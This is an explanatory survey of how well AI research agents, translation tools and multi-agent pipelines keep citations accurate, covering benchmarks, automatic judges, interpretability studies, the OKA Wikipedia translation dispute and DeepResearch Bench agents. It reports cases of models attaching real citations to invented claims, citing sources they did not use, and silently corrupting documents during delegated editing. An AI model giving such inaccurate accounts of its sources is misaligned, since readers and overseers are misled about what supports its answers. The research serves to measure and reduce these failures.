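**Uncited sentences.** According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench is the percentage of citations whose source supports the claim. This is closer to precision than to recall, so an agent could score 100% by citing five easily supported sentences and leaving fifty others uncited. The benchmark also reports the average number of supported citations per task, which partly guards against this. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge decides whether each uncited sentence needed a citation, and those that did get a recall of 0.

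The *DEEPRUBRIC* judge accepts a citation if the passage supports some of the statement's key points. Under this rule, the two citations with partial support in the example above would count, raising precision from 75% to 92% without any change to the answer. The formula used to calculate precision can also change the score substantially. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), the same GPT-3.5 answers had a precision of 39.5% under ALCE and 72.3% under a revised measure, while recall hardly changed.

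Haque and colleagues separately count pages that the checker can't open. If they left these pages out, Gemini's share of supported claims would rise from about 70% to 80%, level with Perplexity's. *CompareDR* (2026) gives its judge stricter instructions than most. The judge must separate supported, partly supported, contradicted and uncited claims from those with too little material to judge, and can't count a failed download as a contradiction. It also can't use a better source found elsewhere to make up for a bad citation, because a claim can be true even though its citation is wrong.

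*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) found 300 evaluation metrics in 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Two systems' citation scores can be safely compared only if they come from the same benchmark and judge.

### How automatic judges decide

ALCE's judge is an entailment model, which predicts whether a passage implies a sentence. Gao and colleagues found that its verdicts matched people's on 85.1% of recall judgements and 77.6% of precision judgements. That is good enough to tell a poor system from a good one, but a gap of two or three points between systems may come from the judge's errors.

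People also care about things that entailment doesn't cover, such as whether the source is credible and whether the citation is redundant. Rao and colleagues describe CiteEval, a framework that also assesses these. Its automatic score had a correlation of 0.731 with human ratings, compared with 0.219 for a standard entailment score. Part of that difference probably arises because the people were rating more than support, so it isn't a fair measure of how well the entailment model judges support.

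Larger language models now often act as judges, but *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports that small models trained for checking, such as MiniCheck, match them at a fraction of the cost. A large judge's record on other tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to checking citations. Haque and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with experts on 80% of paired comparisons and Claude Sonnet 4 on 31%, but the experts were grading the quality of whole reports, not the citations.

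The text a judge is given can matter more than the choice of judge. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o to judge citations from scientists' own papers. It accepted no wrong citations, but it recognised only 16% to 17% of the correct ones when given the cited paper's abstract, and 36% to 38% when given the full text. Small differences in terminology could make it reject a good source. A low support score may therefore mean that the judge wasn't given, or didn't understand, the passage that supports the claim.

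### What CiteGuard's 68.1% measures

Choi and colleagues then built CiteGuard, an agent that searches the scientific literature. They tested it on CiteME, a set of 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation removed. With the model DeepSeek-R1, CiteGuard named the missing paper 68.1% of the time, against 69.2% for people. These scores measure how often the cited paper was found, not how accurately CiteGuard checks whether a citation supports its claim.

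CiteGuard's score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points over five runs, so it's about level with people on this task. But the score depends heavily on the model. The agent scored 45.1% with GPT-4o and 34.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The score also depends on the field. With Kimi-K2, the agent scored 59.7% on CiteME but only 28.3% on 20 biomedical excerpts.

The score is too harsh in one respect, because CiteME accepts only one paper for each sentence when several may support it. When Choi and colleagues also accepted alternatives that human annotators had approved, the Kimi-K2 version's score rose to 71.6%. CiteGuard is therefore useful for suggesting missing sources, but checking whether an existing citation supports its sentence still means reading the cited paper or having a judge read it.

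### Did the model use the source?

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation from a faithful one. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement. For it to be faithful, the source must also be among the documents the model retrieved and have had a causal effect on the statement.

In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany. If it learned the answer in training, it can write "Berlin" without reading anything, then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model did not use the page to answer. The researchers call this post-rationalisation. A reader would see the same text and link if the model had used the page.

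A post-rationalised citation is enough for a reader who only wants to check a fact, if the cited page supports it, but it can credit the wrong people. This happens if a model learned the kelp figure from Adeyemi and Roth's study and cites Lindqvist's article because it matches. Such citations can also mislead a publisher that has corrected an article and wants to know which answers relied on it. Wallat and colleagues add that in law and medicine, readers often can't judge the source themselves, so they take the citation as evidence of how the system reached its answer.

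Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. That passage now contained the phrase but not the fact it had been cited for, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore it.

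When a new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was a random one, 57% if it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, but subtracted how often the model would have cited the passage with nothing planted in it. When they used passages the model had already cited elsewhere, it cited 79% to 90% of them again with planting and 100% without. The high rates came entirely from how the researchers had picked the passages. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, so their 55% may be inflated too.

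The effect persisted when the words were planted in relevant passages that the model hadn't cited. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 9% to 15% of citations moved to the altered passage on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3% did on a set of web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead.

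Both experiments show that matching words can lead a model to cite a source even when a better one is still available to it. In the Ledger case, the planted words come close to stating the answer, which makes the mistake a little more understandable. Neither experiment directly shows that the answer came from memory. The lower figures also don't show that 57% was wrong, because the model and the scoring both differ.

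Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained further with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, though the test was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. This makes sense because the rewards depended on the answer, not the citation.

A more direct test is to change what the source says. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. A model that relied on the passages should give the false fact, and one that relied on memory should give the original. In six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the share rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest.

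These rates depend on how implausible the false date is. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model responded with both dates and a warning that the source looked wrong. That seems the best available response, but the main figures include it as a case of using the passage.

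The four larger models cited sources for claims from memory about as often as for claims from the passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge then ran an entailment model over the answers, and it did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. In this experiment, however, the cited passages contained the wrong date, so an accurate entailment model should have caught the mismatch. The failure also suggests that entailment models can miss a changed date, which would make support scores less reliable in general. A program should compare numbers and dates with the source separately.

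### Inside one small model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to see how it decides to add a citation. For this study, from June 2026, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and simple questions with one-fact answers. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document of the same form. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the useful document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda."

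After writing "Kampala", the model either opens a square bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. The difference between its scores for those two symbols measures how strongly it leans towards citing. The researchers then used activation patching, which copies some of the model's internal values from one run into the other. If copying one component's values from the run with the useful document makes the other run lean towards citing, that component affects the decision. They expressed the effect as a share of the full difference between the runs:

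effect = (patched run − unrelated-document run) ÷ (useful-document run − unrelated-document run)

A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means it did nothing.

The decision turned out to involve many components, in roughly three stages:

1. In the earliest layer, the model enriches its representation of "Uganda" in the document, and that information passes to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the second "Uganda" could switch the citation on or off, although the question was identical in both runs. It works as an internal flag that the document and the question share a name.
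2. In the middle layers, many components add to or block the tendency to cite. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of it, but no single component could produce a citation on its own.
3. In the late layers, the model combines these signals and favours either the bracket or the full stop.

The internal values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive for the citation, as they should have been if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and can be made while the model writes the answer rather than as a result of it.

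They also changed the components' strength to check that they had found the right ones. Amplifying them by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, while weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On harder questions that need several documents, the same increase raised the share of fully correct sets of citations from 0.1% to 2.4%. The mechanism therefore has some influence there too, but the model was still very bad at the task.

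The study shows that a model can produce a sensible-looking citation by matching names, but not that all models do. Llama-3.1-8B is small and dates from 2024, and the main experiment used one document at a time. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer itself, so the separation between answering and citing is an inference. The result is further limited because the unrelated documents apparently concerned other subjects, so matching the name was enough to pick the right document every time. A harder test would offer "Entebbe is a city in Uganda" and see whether the model cites it for a claim about Uganda's capital.

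The planting experiments gave similar results in two other models, one of them 13 times larger, so the reliance on shallow cues is less likely to be specific to Llama. None of this work covers the leading commercial models of late 2026. Patching requires internal values that the companies behind those models don't publish, but outsiders could still plant phrases or change facts in the documents they give the models.

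### Citing while writing, afterwards or by quotation

Developers can have citations added during writing or afterwards, or they can require exact quotations. Schreieder and colleagues found that, among methods that use outside sources, 58% retrieve documents before writing, the most common approach, and 18% search afterwards.

In Gao and colleagues' tests, finding citations after writing scored much lower than citing while writing. When ChatGPT read five passages and cited them as it wrote, recall was 73.6% and precision 72.5%. When it wrote from memory and a program attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, both were 26.7%. The timing of the citations may not explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT had read the passages only in the first case.

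*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares two ways of adding citations to the same answers. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the answers from passages and cited the passages itself, with 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision. A much smaller model then added citations to those answers with the originals removed, and got 54.8% recall and 65.9% precision, for an almost identical F1 score. Rao and colleagues cite a human evaluation by Saxena and colleagues that also found little difference, with error rates of 41% for citing while writing and 37% for citing afterwards. Whether citations support their claims therefore seems to depend much more on giving the model good documents before it writes than on when it adds the citations.

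The timing does matter for faithfulness. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added by a separate search as unfaithful by design, since the search has no access to how the model produced the sentence. A citation written with the answer may or may not be faithful. A product that adds sources afterwards could label them "pages that support this answer" instead of "sources", which suggests that the answer came from them.

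Quotation makes checking easier, because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear on the page, and a reader can check one sentence instead of a whole article. GopherCite, a 2022 system that Rao and colleagues describe, supported its answers with exact quotations from retrieved pages, and people rated 80% of its answers to one set of questions as plausible and supported. But an exact quotation may still not support the claim. Okafor did say "We expected to wait another decade for this", so the quotation would pass an exact-match test, even though it doesn't show that kelp cover rose by 38%.

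## Translating without losing sources, authors and licences

A translation replaces the original wording, so a program can no longer check a quotation by searching for it in the source. A watermark in the original wording also becomes unreliable. Someone reading a Spanish version of the kelp article may not know English, and so depends on the translated page for information about its origin.

Each link or footnote has to stay with the sentence it supports. If the link on "rose 38%" moves to the next sentence, Adeyemi and Roth's study appears to be the source for Tomas Okafor's diving career. Readers also need to be able to look up names and titles, and a library catalogue may not list a study under a title that a translator made up. In its instructions, the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, asks editors to give a foreign work's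 original title, its language and an English version of the title. For a Japanese book, translators also give the title in Latin letters.

Translated quotations need to be labelled as translations. Okafor said "We expected to wait another decade for this", so a Spanish version in quotation marks contains words he never spoke. That does little harm if readers know it's a translation, but someone may later translate the Spanish back into English and print "We thought it would take ten more years" as his exact words. A note with the original English prevents this. The page also has to name Mara Lindqvist, the translator or tool, and the licence.

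### The Open Knowledge Association case

Jonathan Zimmermann, the founder of OKA, writes in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that its 80 translators published 10,000 articles in three years. About half went to the Spanish and Portuguese Wikipedias. A translator chose an article, had an AI tool draft the translation, checked the facts and citations, and published the result under their own account.

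The instructions recommended Claude and ChatGPT and supplied a prompt telling the model not to change the identification numbers of books and papers, add text or omit references. They also warned that models occasionally invent content. The safeguard was the human check, but OKA described its editors as usually new to Wikipedia.

In early 2026, other Wikipedia editors began to notice errors. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France, which cited a page of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page and found nothing about the family. To avoid cherry-picking, Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list and found more errors. Some articles had swapped sources or new sentences with no source. The article on the 1879 French Senate election had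 new paragraphs that cited unrelated material. Other editors complained about broken formatting and about translators with poor English who didn't read through their work.

Pay and pace became part of the dispute. An OKA job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota, and that some of the problem cases involved unusually high output. The advertisement seems old, since it mentions only 1,500 published articles. Still, its target looks high given OKA's own study from late 2025, in which 119 articles took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. At that rate, a 40-hour week produces four or five articles.

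The Wikipedia editors didn't ban OKA, but they decided that an OKA translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked without further notice if another example is found. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it.

Zimmermann accepted that the errors were real but disputed their scale, writing that editors had flagged "well under 1%" of the 10,000 articles. That figure includes only articles in which somebody noticed a problem, so the share with errors could be much higher. Lebleu's check suggests that it is, though it covered too few articles to estimate a rate.

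In OKA's study, *Ten thousand translated articles*, translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publishing it. Of their corrections, 74% fixed problems the AI had introduced and 26% fixed weaknesses in the original articles. Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning. The study gives no separate figure for citations, and because it is based on corrections, it can't show how many errors the translators missed.

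Zimmermann thinks the main risk comes when translators act as editors and fill gaps. In the most serious case, a translator added material that wasn't in the original, along with a citation to an unrelated page. One version of OKA's instructions leaves room for this by giving translators of poorly sourced articles the option to translate everything and look for additional sources. The AI drafts needed plenty of correction too, as the 74% figure shows, but separating translation from editing is still useful because the pipeline can then at least show which step added a claim.

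OKA has since told translators to leave out any sentence whose claims aren't clearly supported by inline sources they have checked themselves. It is also considering peer review and testing a second model that compares the draft with the original, though Zimmermann concedes that this model isn't reliable on its own.

### What English Wikipedia allows

On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule against using language models to create articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and most supported the change (Adair 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now also covers rewriting, with exceptions for translation and for polishing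 an editor's own prose.

Translation has its own rules. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, an editor may put a model's translation into an article only if the editor:

- knows both languages well enough to confirm that it is accurate;
- has removed invented content and other policy violations;
- has checked the original article's sources, is sure the translation reflects them fairly, and has an inline citation for every claim likely to be challenged;
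- has followed the usual translation process, including attribution.

Editors may put raw output in a draft or on their own pages, but only if they tag it for review by someone who knows both languages.

Under the third condition, the editor has to read the sources the article cites as well as keep the translation faithful to the original. An editor who had read those sources would have caught the La Bourdonnaye citation. But the guideline only covers translation from other Wikipedias into English, so it doesn't apply to the half of OKA's output that went to the Spanish and Portuguese editions.

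### Meeting the licence's conditions

The kelp article's licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, treats a translation as an adaptation. All the conditions described in the opening section therefore apply, including share-alike. Creative Commons adds that the credit must not suggest that the licensor endorses the new version. A Spanish edition could meet the conditions like this:

| Condition | In the Spanish version |
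|---|---|
| Credit | "Original article by Mara Lindqvist, *The Saltmarsh Quarterly*" |
| Notices | Any copyright notice and warranty disclaimer the magazine supplied |
| Link to the original | On the English title, "Kelp returns to Sorrel Bay" |
| Statement of changes | "Translated from English with [tool], revised by [name]" |
| Licence | "CC BY-SA 4.0", with a link |
| Same licence for the adaptation | The Spanish text also goes out under CC BY-SA 4.0 |
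| No suggested endorsement | No "authorised edition" unless the magazine authorised it |

The publisher of the Spanish version may sell it but can't stop buyers from copying it under the same terms. A plain "By Mara Lindqvist" would be as misleading on this translation as it would be above an AI summary.

Wikipedia translators mostly credit authors by pointing to the original article. OKA has them write an edit summary that links to the original and refers readers to its history for the authors' names, and add a "translated page" tag to the translation's discussion page. Neither is in the translated article itself, so a program that extracts only the article text loses the record that it is a translation. The standard edit summary also doesn't name the AI tool.

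### Fields for the translator and the tool

Translation files have had a place for this information since 2013. W3C's *Internationalization Tag Set (ITS) Version 2.0* (2013) defines labels that developers can attach to passages in web pages and other XML or HTML files. Its Provenance category has seven fields. Three identify the person, organisation and software that translated the passage, and three more identify those that revised the translation. The seventh links to an external record. In HTML, a machine-translated paragraph with a human reviser could begin like this:

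`<p its-tool="ExampleMT" its-rev-person="Elena Ruiz">`

None of the seven fields is for the original author or the licence, so those need their own metadata. An inline label also holds only one record per passage, so if several people revised a paragraph, the program has to list them in a separate block and link the paragraph to it.

The order of that list doesn't establish who worked first. OASIS's *Provenance example and incorrect timeline assumption* records a complaint about an example in the specification for XLIFF, a file format for exchanging translations. The example treated a stack of records as a timeline, but ITS only recommends chronological order. For dates and sequence, W3C recommends using the external link to point to a record in an open format such as its own provenance model.

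Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI translation tools fill these fields. The standard was workable when it came out, since at least two independent programs had passed each of its tests. A list of its uses from W3C (2013) includes simple machine translation with systems such as Microsoft Translator. But a chatbot asked to translate a page normally returns only the translation. If a person then pastes it into a website, as OKA's translators did, no program adds the labels. In an automated pipeline, the program that calls the model can identify it in the tool field.

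### What researchers have measured

No one appears to have published a measurement of how many citations, source links, bylines or licence notices survive machine translation. The closest studies cover markup, the tags in a file that hold links, footnotes and formatting.

For *CzechDocs*, Jon and Bojar (2026) collected 77 documents, mostly information for foreigners living in Czechia, with versions in other languages. They tested two small models on 19 of the web pages and scored the results from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a human translation. They calculated the score both with and without the tags.

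| Method | gpt-4.1-nano: with tags | gpt-4.1-nano: words only | Aya Expanse 8B: with tags | Aya Expanse 8B: words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged text, plain request to translate | 25.4 | 54.6 | 75.7 | 52.4 |
| Tagged text, told to keep the tags | 87.8 | 55.4 | 83.6 | 51.4 |
| Tags removed, then reinserted | 89.0 | 50.4 | 89.6 | 49.5 |

In the last method, the model translates plain text, and a second program works out which translated words correspond to which original words and puts the tags back around them. This gave the best scores with tags but lowered the wording score by two to five points. For gpt-4.1-nano, an explicit instruction did nearly as well and kept the better wording. Adding the rest of the document as context lowered the model's score with tags from 87.8 to 79.5.

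These scores aren't the percentage of tags that came through, so a score of 87.8 doesn't mean that 88% did. The researchers also didn't separate links from bold type.

*Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure, the share of documents whose tag structure exactly matched that of a professional translation. The researchers translated software manuals between English and Japanese and between English and Chinese. When they gave the model instructions and examples, 67% to 82% of documents matched, depending on language direction. After they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct structure, 87% to 88% matched. About one document in eight still differed, though sometimes by a single tag.

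Even an exact match doesn't guarantee that every source is in the right place, because a footnote can move to another sentence in the same paragraph without changing the structure. Song and colleagues also tried extracting the text, translating it in pieces and reassembling the document. This preserved the overall structure but had trouble with tags inside sentences, such as links and footnote markers, because their positions shift from one language to another.

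### Locking the references

Keeping source details away from the model, as with the numbered sources in AI answers, also works for translation. *LaTeXTrans* (2025) does this for scientific papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting language. It replaces commands and other untranslatable parts with placeholders and translates the rest. Authors can define their own LaTeX environments, which no fixed list can fully cover, so it uses a model to identify which unfamiliar ones need translating. Fixed rules should be enough for most source details, because web addresses, identification numbers and page references have recognisable forms.

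The same method works for an article:

1. The program replaces each link, footnote and identifier with a numbered placeholder. It stores the original and the sentence it came from. A link gets an opening and a closing placeholder, because the words between them need translating.
2. The model translates the text, with an instruction to keep each placeholder with the same claim.
3. The program restores the stored originals and keeps their numbers as hidden identifiers.
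4. The program compares the two versions. Every number should appear as often as in the original, in the sentence that translates the one it came from. A person looks at anything that fails.

For the first sentence of the kelp article, the model would receive:

> Kelp cover in Sorrel Bay {1}rose 38%{/1} between 2019 and 2025.

It might return:

> Entre 2019 y 2025, la cobertura de kelp en Sorrel Bay {1}aumentó un 38 %{/1}.

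The link has moved from the middle of the sentence to the end, which is correct in Spanish. The program should therefore check which sentence contains the link, not how far the link is from the start of the text. If the model merges or splits sentences, the program has to match them up first or compare paragraphs instead.

This procedure catches references that the model drops, duplicates or swaps. It also catches new ones, like those in the Senate election article, because they have no stored original. It misses added sentences without a source, because they contain no placeholder, so the program should also flag any translated sentence with no counterpart in the original.

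Comparing placeholders and numbers can't catch a citation that was already wrong in the original, or a mistranslation next to an intact link. If the original says kelp cover rose *by* 38% and the model writes "aumentó al 38 %" (rose *to* 38%), the placeholders and the number still match, but the linked study doesn't support the translated sentence.

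## Passing sources through a chain of AI agents

Deep research systems often split the work among several agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. A searcher queries the web and summarises the pages it finds. A researcher uses those summaries to write notes, with citations, on one part of the question. An orchestrator assigns the tasks, collects the notes and writes the final report, often without opening any of the pages.

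Suppose a user asks for a report on kelp recovery. The searcher condenses Mara Lindqvist's article to "Kelp cover in Sorrel Bay rose 38%" and adds the link. The researcher combines this with findings from four other articles, writes "Kelp cover rose at five sites", and cites only three of the five articles. The orchestrator writes "Kelp has begun to recover" and cites nothing. None of these sentences is false, but a reader of the report can't trace the claim to Lindqvist's article or to the study by Adeyemi and Roth that she linked to.

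Each time one agent passes text to another, the link between a statement and its source can break. Rewriting removes the wording that a program could have matched to the source page, and merging statements from different sources produces a sentence that needs several citations.

### How losses compound

If each of four handovers kept 90% of the citations, and each loss were independent of the others, about 66% would remain:

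0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

With 95% kept at each step, 81% would remain, and with 80%, only 41%.

Real losses aren't independent. An orchestrator that leaves out a reference list loses every citation at once. And a detail that survives the first rewrite may be of a kind that models tend to keep, which makes it more likely to survive the next.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found this second pattern. They passed an invented 195-word news article through 100 successive agents, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told each to share the important parts with the next. They tracked 26 details and repeated the experiment 100 times. On average, 34% of the details were left at the end, and nearly all the loss came in the first 20 steps. If the chains had kept losing details at that early rate, less than 1% would have remained.

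The place name survived in every chain. Quotations, percentages and hedges such as "likely to" mostly disappeared within three steps, and people's names lasted somewhat longer. When the researchers asked the last agent to write for a human reader, it couldn't restore what was missing. Readers rated text from the end of such chains more credible and polished than the original, so they're unlikely to notice the loss. The article had no links or byline, but the results suggest that attributions such as "according to Okafor" are easily lost.

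Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, got a very different result with a strong commercial model. Six agents in turn received a brief containing twelve facts and had to pass on all of it. In each of five message formats, at least 97.3% of the facts remained after six handovers. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept only 61% to 82%.

The instructions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents were told to pass on the important parts, so they had to leave something out, while Zeng's agents had to pass on everything. Agents in deep research systems are mostly told to condense, so Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment is closer to how those systems work.

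Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains. The wrong name was still there at the end of the chain in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. A misattribution that enters early will therefore probably reach the reader, even if later agents copy carefully.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

The usual citation check compares a finished report with the pages it cites. It can show that a sentence lacks support but not which agent caused the problem. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent's output with the material that agent received. The test assumes that the inputs are correct, so an agent passes if it accurately repeats a mistake in its input.

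For each sentence that needs a citation, a language model, GPT-5 mini, goes through these steps:

1. It finds all the passages in the agent's inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
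4. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If those aren't enough to support it, the error is insufficient citations.

"Hallucination" is a broad category here, because it includes sentences that the inputs support only in part. The study gives examples of all four errors:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | A researcher made up commands for scheduling Google cloud servers and cited the real documentation, which doesn't contain them |
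| Uncited input reliance | An orchestrator took a point about AI in finance from a note with no source, then attached a journal article |
| Uncited output | An orchestrator paraphrased a note on Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation |
| Insufficient citations | A researcher cited a PwC press release for a $1 billion investment and for its share of the firm's income, which came from other documents |

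The test for snippets, which are verbatim excerpts from pages, is simpler. The model checks whether the full page supports the snippet, since an excerpt can leave out context that changes its meaning.

Hirsch and colleagues checked the method by having two annotators label each of 50 sentences from one system, with a third settling disagreements. The automatic verdict matched the final human label 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.62 between the method and the people, and 0.71 between the annotators. Because the automatic verdict differed from the human label for about one sentence in four, a gap of a few points between two agents means little, but many of the gaps in the study are far larger.

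### Which agents lose the source

The study, from August 2026, covered the three top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench as of May: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. The researchers ran 20 of the benchmark's English tasks and sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task.

| System | Agent | Model or service | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher: snippets | Tavily | 3.8% |
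| AI-Q | Searcher: summary of several pages | Tavily | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher: snippets | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher: summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts the report | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
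| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher: summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time had the lowest error rates, from 0.9% to 14.9%. With a single page, there is only one source to credit. AI-Q's searcher also summarised all the pages returned for a query together, and its error rate for those summaries was 62.0%.

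The choice of model matters too. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit both summarised single pages, but TrajectoryKit's model made mistakes far more often. Hirsch and colleagues think the model's ability explains much of the pattern across agents, though they didn't run the same system with different models to test this.

They then traced errors in the final reports. Citation recall, the share of statements fully supported by their cited sources, was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each sentence that failed this test, they checked the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator had handled its inputs correctly, they checked the agent that wrote the passage it had relied on, and continued back until they found an error or reached a web page.

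In AI-Q, 84.7% of the final-report errors were traced to the orchestrator and 14.8% to the researcher, even though the researcher's error rate was more than twice the orchestrator's. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never gets into the report. Another is that the trace runs backwards and stops at the first error, so if both agents mishandled a claim, the error counts only against the orchestrator. Fixing the orchestrator therefore wouldn't necessarily remove 84.7% of the errors, because some of those sentences may also contain an error from an earlier step.

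The three systems also failed in different ways. About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors and 30% were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors were citation errors. Some MS-Agent reports cited internal notes with labels like "[Note: 02e74b]", which mean nothing to a reader. Of TrajectoryKit's errors, 95% were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attributed to a source that doesn't contain it.

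Some errors started early and passed every later test. AI-Q's searcher wrote that a new US Space Force office would feed tracking data into joint databases, a claim that appeared in none of the retrieved pages. The researcher repeated it with links to two real articles, and the orchestrator summarised it with links to three. The orchestrator also made the invented server commands harder to spot by replacing them with a vague phrase about "scheduled bounds" while keeping the link to the documentation.

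### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. In one, they replaced the researchers' notes in the orchestrator's input with the raw snippets from the pages the notes cited. In the other, they added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
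|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Raw snippets in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so a gain of five points is encouraging but not certain. All three versions ran on the same tasks, which makes the comparison less uncertain than those errors suggest. The evidence for the rise in precision from raw snippets is stronger.

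With the instruction, sentences without a citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so incomplete citations and uncited notes made up a larger share of the errors that remained. A model told to cite everything will cite more often, but it may still leave out a source or rely on a note that never had one. Nobody has reported what happens when a builder makes both changes.

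### Damage from repeated editing

In both AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator revises the report after drafting it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how repeated editing changes a document.

Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, genealogy and music notation. Each editing task is paired with one that undoes it. For example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would recover the original, so any difference counts as damage. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares content and ignores harmless changes, such as 200 g becoming 0.2 kg in a recipe.

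After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the 19 models had lost half of the content on average. The best three lost about a quarter. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 73.1% and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%. GPT 5.4 fell below 60% when the researchers extended the test to 100 edits. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

These results also show why multiplying the score from one round trip doesn't reliably predict the score after many. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 94.2% after the first round trip. If every later one had done the same damage independently, it would have ended at 55% (0.942 to the tenth power), well below its actual score. About 80% of the damage across models came from occasional round trips that lowered the score by ten points or more. Half of the Opus runs had no failure that large in 20 edits, so an average score combines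 nearly intact documents with badly damaged ones, and a builder who spot-checks three documents could easily see only good ones.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Laban and colleagues didn't score citations separately. If citations follow the same pattern, stronger models will drop fewer of them but give more wrong page numbers, which are harder to notice.

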